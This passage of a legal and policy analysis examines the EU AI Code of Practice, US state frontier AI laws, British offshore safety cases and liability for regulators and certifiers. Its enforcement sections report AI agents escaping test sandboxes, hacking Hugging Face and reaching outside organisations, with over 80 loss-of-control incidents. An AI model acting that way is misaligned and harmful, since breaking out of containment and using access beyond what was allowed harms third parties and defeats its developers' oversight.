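The change to acceptable risk matters most for whether developers keep reducing risk. The first draft would have required a developer to describe how it would go below the intolerable level, a requirement similar to Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The final code has no such requirement. In the chemical plant example, a developer that found its cyber risk acceptable without the $100,000 monitoring tool could argue that it did not need the tool. The AI Office could reply that the final code often expects developers to use the best available methods, but that argument would be harder to win.

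Some changes made the code stricter. It no longer offers cost-benefit analysis as a way to justify releasing a model above the limit, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes weighing benefits against risk its main test. The deadlines for reporting incidents are also much clearer than "without undue delay".

### What did companies gain from their access?

Model developers had separate "Provider Workshops", a channel that most participants lacked. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes the drafts as reflecting the views of people in both these workshops and the working groups.

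In April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI". CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the two groups named. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

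The complaints continued until the final weeks. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They argued that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the work. The European Writers' Council, one of the participants, also called the procedure flawed in its statement *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

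There is strong evidence that access was unequal. This is not necessarily improper, because Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite model developers to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

It is much harder to show that this access changed the text. Companies wanted a lighter code and the experts removed some commitments, but possibly for other reasons.

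The removal of discrimination shows how hard it is to tell whether companies influenced the code. In March 2025 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, to protest about the drafts. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes them as calling the narrowing of the law's rules on systemic risk a "dangerous, undemocratic move". The Act's introductory recitals support their reading by mentioning discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. But the Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too, so the experts could have dropped discrimination without any pressure from companies.

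Dropping the commitment to minimise risk further is more suspicious, because nothing in Article 55 obviously required the experts to drop it. But they were also simplifying the whole text. In the third draft they removed the detailed performance indicators planned for each commitment, and between that draft and the final version they cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to ten. To tell which changes came from lobbying and which from simplification, investigators would need to compare each company's requests with the experts' reasons for each change.

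The companies also did not get everything they wanted. The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, and Meta refused to sign even the final version. The experts who wrote the safety and security chapter mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They call the result the best framework of its kind in the world, though they are judging their own work.

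Industry's most important influence probably came before the first draft. That draft already let each developer set its own tiers, so lobbying over later drafts cannot explain the choice. It cites, as one of the documents it drew on, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk "intolerable", and the experts used the same word six months later. This is the agenda-setting that the people interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried about. It doesn't prove capture, because the experts may have copied the approach for lack of a better one.

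### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some names on an April copy of the list were gone by September. Most of the smaller signatories probably do not need the safety chapter, which was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties on systemic risk.

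Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. It evidently found the safety commitments easier to accept. Meta did not sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign either.

A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and has to find another way to prove that it does.

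### What signing does under the AI Act

Articles 53 and 55 give developers three ways to show that they have met their duties.

| Route | What the developer can rely on |
|---|---|
| Code of practice | It can use its adherence to the code to demonstrate compliance, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard |
| Harmonised standard | The law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers |
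| Neither | It must show the Commission that it has another adequate method |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission would have to prove a breach. Signing the code does not give a company this presumption, and the code includes a warning that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

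The stronger protection may come from a less open process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies dominate the European bodies that write AI standards, and that these bodies work in private. If the same bodies write the standard for the most capable models, outsiders may have fewer drafts to compare than they had with the code.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. They approved the code's method but not any developer's risk tiers, which can differ widely between signatories. A signatory therefore cannot claim that the EU has accepted its level of risk.

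The assessment still helps signatories, because the Commission would find it awkward to punish a developer for carrying out commitments it had declared adequate. But the code is loose enough that the Commission could still argue that a developer's risk tiers were not "appropriate" or were badly justified. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and its 2025 guidelines say it will concentrate on checking whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

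Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount, so signing may reduce a fine but cannot prevent one. A developer that signed and then ignored its own framework would probably get little reduction.

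As adopted in 2024, the Act also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal legal act. The Act does not specify exactly what this would change. In September 2026, the Commission still described the code as voluntary on its website and still allowed xAI to meet the obligations covered by two chapters in other ways, which suggests that it had not taken this step.

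### Does the code bind a court in a damages case?

None of this binds a national court deciding whether a developer must compensate someone. Articles 53, 55 and 56 of the AI Act govern the relationship between developers and the Commission. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, so they have to sue under the EU's product liability directive or their country's general law.

Suppose the residents near the chemical plant sue in a European country, and the developer has signed the code. The developer shows the court its framework, its finding that the cyber risk was acceptable, and proof that the AI Office received both. These documents would not excuse a defective product under the directive. In a claim based on carelessness, the court could treat adherence to the code as evidence of reasonable care, much as most American courts would. The AI Office's silence should carry little weight,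 because officials may not have examined that part of the report.

The developer's report on the model could also help the residents, because it must list the conditions under which the risk would no longer be acceptable. If one of those conditions was a rise in coordinated misuse, and the developer saw that rise and did nothing, the residents would have a strong argument. The AI Office has to keep the report confidential, but under the directive a court can order the developer to disclose evidence.

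Breaking the code would not automatically make the developer liable, because the code is voluntary. The residents would have to argue that the same failure broke Article 55, which is compulsory. If they can persuade the court that Article 55 is meant to prevent this kind of harm, they could then ask it to presume that the model was defective. German law offers a similar route, since anyone who breaks a statute that protects individuals can owe them damages. A developer would reply that Article 55 protects society in general rather than individuals.

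A formal decision by the Commission that a developer had broken the Act would carry more weight than the code. Unlike EU competition law, the AI Act does not expressly forbid national courts from contradicting the Commission's decisions, but judges would be very reluctant to do so and could ask the EU's Court of Justice to resolve the question. Even if the court accepted the decision, the residents would have to prove that the breach caused the fire.

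### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so whether the Commission can act can depend on when a model was released.

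The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives the 24th in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A company can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the AI Office can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

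The requests do not establish that anyone broke the law. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission refused to name the recipients because it had sent them "simple requests for information".

The Commission's tone hardened in September, after several AI systems had broken out of their test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

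In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Both companies had signed the whole code, but this did not spare them from a formal inquiry.

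Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the hacking happened during tests and the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Virkkunen holds that the rules cover a model's whole life. The code supports her to some extent, because signatories promise to manage risks during development as well as after release. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But these promises are voluntary and cannot extend the Act to a model it does not cover.

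The AI Office's ability to check what developers send it may matter as much as its legal powers. When the code came out, the experts who wrote its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical experts far more than usual. They also warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. Since then, the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and Virkkunen has said the office draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

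By mid-October the Commission had not announced a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. If it finds a breach, the size of the fine will first indicate how much credit a developer gets for signing the code.

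## Can a public risk number make developers more accountable?

EU officials check how a developer manages its risks without approving the level it chose. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it but don't require any official to accept the limits in it. These laws help test the case for government approval of risk levels because they show how much a government can enforce without it.

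Supporters of ratification can make five arguments. An official number would let a court tell when a developer had broken its limit. The developer could not quietly relax that limit. The public would gain a say in a risk it bears. All developers would face the same rule, so none would lose business by being stricter than its rivals. An injured person could use a violation of the limit to support a negligence claim.

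### What the three states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), its strictest duties fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish their framework, review it every year and report on each new model before release. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

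The law also penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", according to the penalty section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). The fine can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, as comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) show.

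| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Official approval of the risk level | None | None | None |

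Legislators in California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the July 2025 draft, auditors would have checked, starting in 2030, whether each company followed its own protocols. Even under that draft, they would not have assessed whether the company's level of risk was acceptable.

None of the three laws protects a complying developer from lawsuits by people its model injures. However, California does not let the public sue over a breach of SB 53. The law gives a right to sue only to employees whose company retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

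### Enforcement so far

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The company did not have to report the attack to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. Mission Local (2026) reports that an official from the state's emergency office told a legislative committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

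OpenAI then asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of models, during training or evaluation, for incidents that could compromise a third party's confidential information.

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, the first such suit by any state. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) lists its legal grounds on the front page as unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older laws than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. He wants a court to order safer testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging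 Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The allegations are unproven, but the suit shows that a state can sue a company over its safety promises even when the state's frontier AI law does not cover an incident. The fines are a weakness. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger.

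New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted its own only in July. California may soon go further. Mondaq reported that Governor Newsom's September order raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

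### Proving a breach

A court can check a promise about events much more easily than one about probabilities. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If its framework had promised to suspend testing after the fifth such incident, the company's own logs could have proved a breach. A promise to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below one in 1,000 would have been little use, because a court could not have worked out that chance from the attack or the other incidents.

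A numerical limit would help hold a developer accountable if its own staff had estimated the risk. If the limit were one in 1,000, an internal memo with an estimate of one in 500 would be powerful evidence against the company. But managers who expected this might stop asking staff for estimates, so the law would have to require them.

Promises in words can also be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous but that it had complied, because it meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy. Officials could prevent such disputes by insisting on precise commitments, which is much easier than deciding how much risk is acceptable.

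Investigators also need access to the evidence. OpenAI let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the July attack. Their report covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents. An official risk number would not have given the researchers or Bonta more information.

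The first argument therefore supports having developers publish specific commitments and giving someone the power to inspect their records. Officials would not need to approve the level of risk.

### Relaxing a limit

Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened their own limits. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law lets a developer relax its limit as long as it does so publicly. For example, a developer could double its acceptable level of risk, publish the new framework with competition as the reason, and still comply.

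To prevent this, a government needs the power to refuse the change. So the second argument requires official approval only if the aim is to stop developers from loosening their limits, rather than to make them admit it. But a developer that needs permission to return to a looser limit may be reluctant to try a stricter one.

Laws that require publication may also be vulnerable in court. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging another California law, which makes developers summarise their training data. It argues that the law breaches the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeal ruling could undermine disclosure laws generally. A limit on risk should be easier to defend against this objection because it regulates what a company does rather than what it says.

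### A say for the public

Disclosure tells people about a risk without letting them change it. SB 53 provides only limited disclosure, because developers report serious incidents to the emergency office rather than to the public. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the office must publish an annual summary from 1 January 2027, but with the details anonymised and combined.

Accountability is the best argument for official involvement, because a developer that publishes its own limit does not have to listen to objections. An agency can publish a proposed limit, invite comments, respond to the main criticisms and defend its decision in court. A number also makes objections easier to state. Residents near a chemical plant can argue that a risk of one in 1,000 is too high, but a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is hard to dispute.

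But officials could also approve a number in a private meeting with the developer, which would give the public no more say than before. The procedure therefore matters more than the number. An agency could give people a say in which safeguards a developer must use without setting a probability.

### One rule for every developer

Suppose two developers are about to release rival models, and each could delay its release by a month to run more safety tests. The tests would save each company $100 million in damages and bad publicity. The delay would cost each company $50 million in lost sales if both wait, but a company that waits alone would lose another $200 million to its rival. Both would be better off if they both ran the tests, but neither will do so without knowing that the other will.

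A published commitment does not solve this problem, and SB 53 can make it worse. A company that promises the extra tests can be fined for skipping them, while a rival that promised nothing can skip them without breaking a rule. In September 2026, the state legislators behind the first AI safety laws asked companies to agree to a safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* reported. Companies could leave a voluntary pact whenever waiting became too expensive.

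The fourth argument therefore requires an official rule, but not necessarily ratification. If an agency approved the risk levels that two developers proposed, one in 1,000 for the first and one in 2,000 for the second, the stricter company would still be at a disadvantage. A common minimum would help, and it could be a risk limit or just a month of compulsory tests. A common test is easier to enforce than a risk limit, because two companies can reach the same risk number with very different assumptions.

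### Using a violation in a negligence suit

A violation usually carries more weight in court than compliance does, so supporters can argue that an official risk number would help injured people more than developers. But injured people can already use a developer's published commitments, at least in California, where SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer switched off monitoring it had promised, that could support a claim of negligence per se, as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

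The residents in the chemical plant example would have to show that SB 53 was meant to protect people like them. A legislative finding in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) would help, because it states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The developer would reply that legislators left enforcement to the attorney general, but that should not defeat the claim, since the residents would be suing for ordinary negligence and using the breach only as proof. They would also have to show that the monitoring would have stopped the hackers.

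A breach of an official limit would be stronger evidence that the risk was unreasonable, because the developer could not argue that it had promised more than it needed to. But a claimant would rarely be able to prove a breach.

### Britain's offshore safety cases

Only two of the five arguments, those for giving the public a say and for setting a common rule, clearly need officials to do more than enforce published promises. British law on offshore oil and gas goes further than the state AI laws by requiring a company to have a regulator accept its account of its risks, but it doesn't make the regulator responsible for those risks.

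On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that a government inspection a few weeks earlier had been too superficial to test the platform's safety. His 1990 report recommended that each operator should have to show how it controlled its own dangers, instead of just following detailed government rules. The resulting regulations took effect in 1993.

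The operator first writes a safety case, a document that identifies everything that could cause a major accident, estimates the risks and justifies the precautions. The operator must consult the workers' safety representatives, so some of the people at risk have a say, but it does not have to publish the document. Specialists from the regulator, originally the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) alone, question the evidence and can reject the case. An installation may not operate without an accepted safety case. The operator must then follow it, review it at least every five years and submit major changes for acceptance.

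Numbers are part of the safety case. Under HSE's guidance on the 1992 regulations, the yearly chance of losing a platform's temporary refuge, where the crew shelters before evacuation, should be no higher than about one in 1,000. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE also proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above one in 5,000. SB 53 sets a similar threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but attaches no probability to it.

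#### The duty that remains after acceptance

An operator that stays within these numbers must still reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The legal test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which part of an unsupported mine roadway fell and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal held that an employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

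This is stricter than Geistfeld's formula, which in the chemical plant example requires a tool only if it costs no more than $500,000 a year. HSE has not set how far a cost must exceed the benefit to be "grossly" disproportionate. If the threshold were three times the benefit, ALARP would require the tool at up to $1.5 million a year, even though the developer was already at the approved level of one in 1,000.

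The burden of proof also helps the regulator. In a criminal case under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the company must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Under this rule, an AI developer would have to explain why it rejected the $100,000 tool, whereas under American negligence law the residents would have to show that the developer should have bought it.

Operators with accepted safety cases have faced prosecution. After a gas leak killed two workers on Shell's Brent Bravo platform in 2003, Shell pleaded guilty to safety offences and paid a £900,000 fine. Total paid £1.125 million over a 2012 leak from its Elgin platform that took more than seven weeks to stop. By contrast, prosecutors never charged Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha before safety cases existed.

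Acceptance does not block private lawsuits either. But since 2013, injured people have generally been unable to sue just because an employer broke a health and safety regulation, and must prove negligence instead. Britain therefore relies more on the regulator to punish violations than supporters of public risk numbers might expect.

### What evaluations of safety cases found

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since the regime began. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If such disasters happened about once every 20 years, as the period before 1988 very roughly suggests, the chance of going 33 years without one by luck would still be one in five. Operators also changed their equipment and working methods for reasons unrelated to the regime.

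Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations to see how well operators maintained the equipment that prevents major accidents. It reported poor physical condition on many of them and long delays in essential maintenance. These installations had accepted safety cases, so acceptance had not ensured that operators did what those documents described. The inspections did show that the regulator kept checking after acceptance.

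The worst known example comes from military aviation, which has its own safety-case rules. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the fire hazard, but that the people who prepared it had treated it as a paperwork exercise. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a year of sales without a disaster as proof that its model was safe.

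Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe, when they should look for ways it could fail. She also found little research comparing safety cases with other kinds of regulation, so their record does not show that they prevent more accidents than good detailed rules would.

The evidence on responsibility is clearer. The regulator had accepted Shell's and Total's safety cases, but the companies could not shift the blame to it because the law kept the duty to reduce risk on them. British law thus answers much of the objection that ratification would let a company hand its responsibility to the government, because it combines acceptance with a continuing duty, a regulator that can prosecute, and no immunity from private claims. A government that copied only the acceptance would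 omit the other three, which keep the company responsible.

ALARP would be harder to apply to AI. Offshore inspectors can compare a platform's valves and fire walls with established good practice, and engineers know roughly how much risk each one removes. Few AI safeguards have such a record, so a developer could more easily claim that an expensive one would achieve little. A regulator could require the developer to test the safeguard before rejecting it. In the chemical plant example, the developer would have to run the $100,000 tool against simulated attacks and show officials the results.

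## Who answers if the government approves the wrong level?

British offshore operators stay responsible for their risks after the regulator accepts their safety cases. If an AI law instead made approval a full defence, people injured by an approved model could not recover damages from the developer. They would then try to sue the officials who approved it, and in the United States they would usually lose.

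### Suing a federal agency

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to suits over injuries that federal employees cause through negligence, if a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. But it made an exception for "discretionary functions", meaning decisions the law leaves to officials' judgment. The exception applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so it can cover careless decisions.

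In July 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory on a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The government had certified the 707's design in 1958, and the airline and the victims' families sued it because they believed the lavatory's waste bin broke a federal fire safety rule. No record showed that an official had ever examined the bin.

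The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims in United States v. Varig Airlines (1984). The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers, while one manufacturer estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings and changes for a single large aircraft, so officials checked only samples of a manufacturer's work. The justices held that deciding how much to check meant weighing safety against limited staff and money, and that courts should not second-guess such decisions. They said the officials had taken "calculated risks" and that the FAA's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it".

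Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, again unanimously, the government's argument that the exception protected everything a regulator does. Kevan Berkovitz had caught polio from an oral vaccine in 1979, when he was two months old, and was left almost completely paralysed. The Court held that the exception applies only if officials had a choice and the choice involved public policy. Federal rules required officials to receive certain test data before they licensed a vaccine, so the family could sue over their claim that officials had issued the licence without it. They could also sue if officials had never decided whether the vaccine met the safety standards, or had decided that it did not and licensed it anyway.

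The justices did not decide what happens when officials check a product and wrongly conclude that it complies. The answer depends on whether the check involves policy choices or only applying objective scientific standards.

*Berkovitz* did not make aircraft approvals much easier to challenge. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the exception still protected an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft.

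### Which side of the line would an AI approval fall on?

Choosing an acceptable chance of disaster is clearly a policy judgment, so the exception would almost certainly protect it. Officials would be more exposed to liability if they skipped a step that the law required.

| What went wrong | Could injured people sue the US government? |
|---|---|
| The agency accepted a yearly risk of one in 1,000, which was too lenient | Almost certainly not |
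| The agency spot-checked the developer's tests and missed a fault | Probably not, as in Varig |
| The agency wrongly concluded that the model met the limit | Probably not, if estimating the risk involved policy choices |
| The agency approved the model without test results that the statute required | Yes, as in Berkovitz |
| The agency found that the model exceeded a binding limit and approved it anyway | Yes, unless the law allowed exceptions |

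The third row would probably matter most in practice. An official who estimates the risk of an AI disaster has to decide which harms count and how cautious to be when evidence is missing, and the government would argue that these are policy choices. That argument would be weaker if the rule set a fixed test, such as requiring a filter to block 95% of a standard set of dangerous requests.

Congress could not solve the problem by writing the number into a statute, because another part of the same exception protects employees who carry out a statute with due care, even if the statute turns out to be invalid. But Congress could list the evidence an agency must have before it approves a model. Officials who ignored the list would expose the government to lawsuits, though a long list might make them slower to ask for new kinds of evidence.

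Even if the exception did not apply, a claim would be hard to win. The residents near the chemical plant would have to show that the missing test would have kept the model off the market. They would have no jury, and the Act does not allow punitive damages. They also could not sue the official personally for negligence, because a 1988 law turns such a suit into a claim against the government, even if an exception blocks that claim.

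### When a private certifier approves a dangerous product

Private certifiers do not have this immunity unless a legislature grants it, as the FRONTIER Act would for IVOs. The longest-running litigation over certifiers' liability concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

Under EU law, PIP could not sell its implants without approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a member state designates but the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and the implant's design in 2004. From October 2002 PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone gel. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went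 into liquidation the same month. About 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands abroad had the implants.

With PIP insolvent, the women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany, claimed €40,000. Her case reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a certifier owes them damages. Germany's federal court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

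French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that more than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. The appeal court in Paris then held TÜV partly liable but rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Paris ruling contradicted both Schmitt and a decision by a third appeal court, in Versailles.

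France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, settled the main question in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It hid its purchases of unapproved gel but did not falsify its records of the approved one, and TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The court agreed with the Aix appeal court that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. But it sent the question of damages to another appeal court, because the Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

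EFE reported that the Toulon court made the first final awards on 29 January 2026, nearly 16 years after the discovery. The 371 women who won awards will receive between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Their lawyer expected further decisions over the next two years.

The French judges faulted TÜV for missing a warning sign in records it had checked, but did not decide whether it had accepted too much risk. An AI assessor would be in a similar position if it checked a developer's logs and failed to notice that the model had answered ten million requests in a day while the misuse filter had checked only two million. It would be much harder to hold an assessor liable for accepting a risk estimate of one in 1,000 that should have been one in 200, unless the developer's records contradicted the estimate.

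### A government that people can sue

French law also lets people sue the state for approving a dangerous product. From 1972, banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used chlordecone, an insecticide that persists in soil and water and increases the risk of prostate cancer. In 1975, 76 workers at a Virginia factory suffered severe poisoning, and the United States banned chlordecone two years later. JSS's *Le chlordécone, un scandale sanitaire aux maigres réponses judiciaires* (2026) reports that France did not withdraw it until 1990, and that the agriculture ministry, under pressure from the banana industry, allowed its use on the islands for three more years.

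In March 2025 an administrative appeal court in Paris ruled that the state was at fault for authorising the insecticide, letting its use continue and failing to inform the population, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. An American court would probably have treated the first two decisions as discretionary. But the government told the Assemblée nationale that only 11 of nearly 1,300 claimants won compensation, for anxiety about developing a serious illness. A right to sue the regulator therefore does not guarantee compensation when people struggle to prove individual harm.

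### Can voters or legislators punish a bad approval?

If the courts can't hold officials responsible, people usually look to politics to do it. Congress can question officials in public, cut an agency's budget or change its powers, and voters can replace the president who appointed its head. These methods work best when harm follows soon after a decision, but a very large, low-probability disaster is unlikely to happen soon after the approval.

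Suppose an official approves a yearly risk of one in 1,000 and stays in office for four years. The chance of a disaster in that time is about one in 250. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still only about one in 25, so the official has a 96% chance of leaving office without a disaster. Voters could not tell a good approval from a bad one by its results.

Drug regulators are often said to have the opposite problem. They may be too cautious, because patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than patients who die waiting for a delayed one. An AI regulator might feel the same pressure over frequent, visible harms, but rarely over a disaster that, if it happens at all, will probably happen under a successor.

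After a disaster, blame is easier to assign but may be unfair. Suppose experts had thought a yearly risk of one in 100 was as likely as one in 1,000. Once a disaster happens, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one. An inquiry would then have good reason to conclude that the approved estimate was wrong, but it would need the agency's records to tell whether the official should have known.

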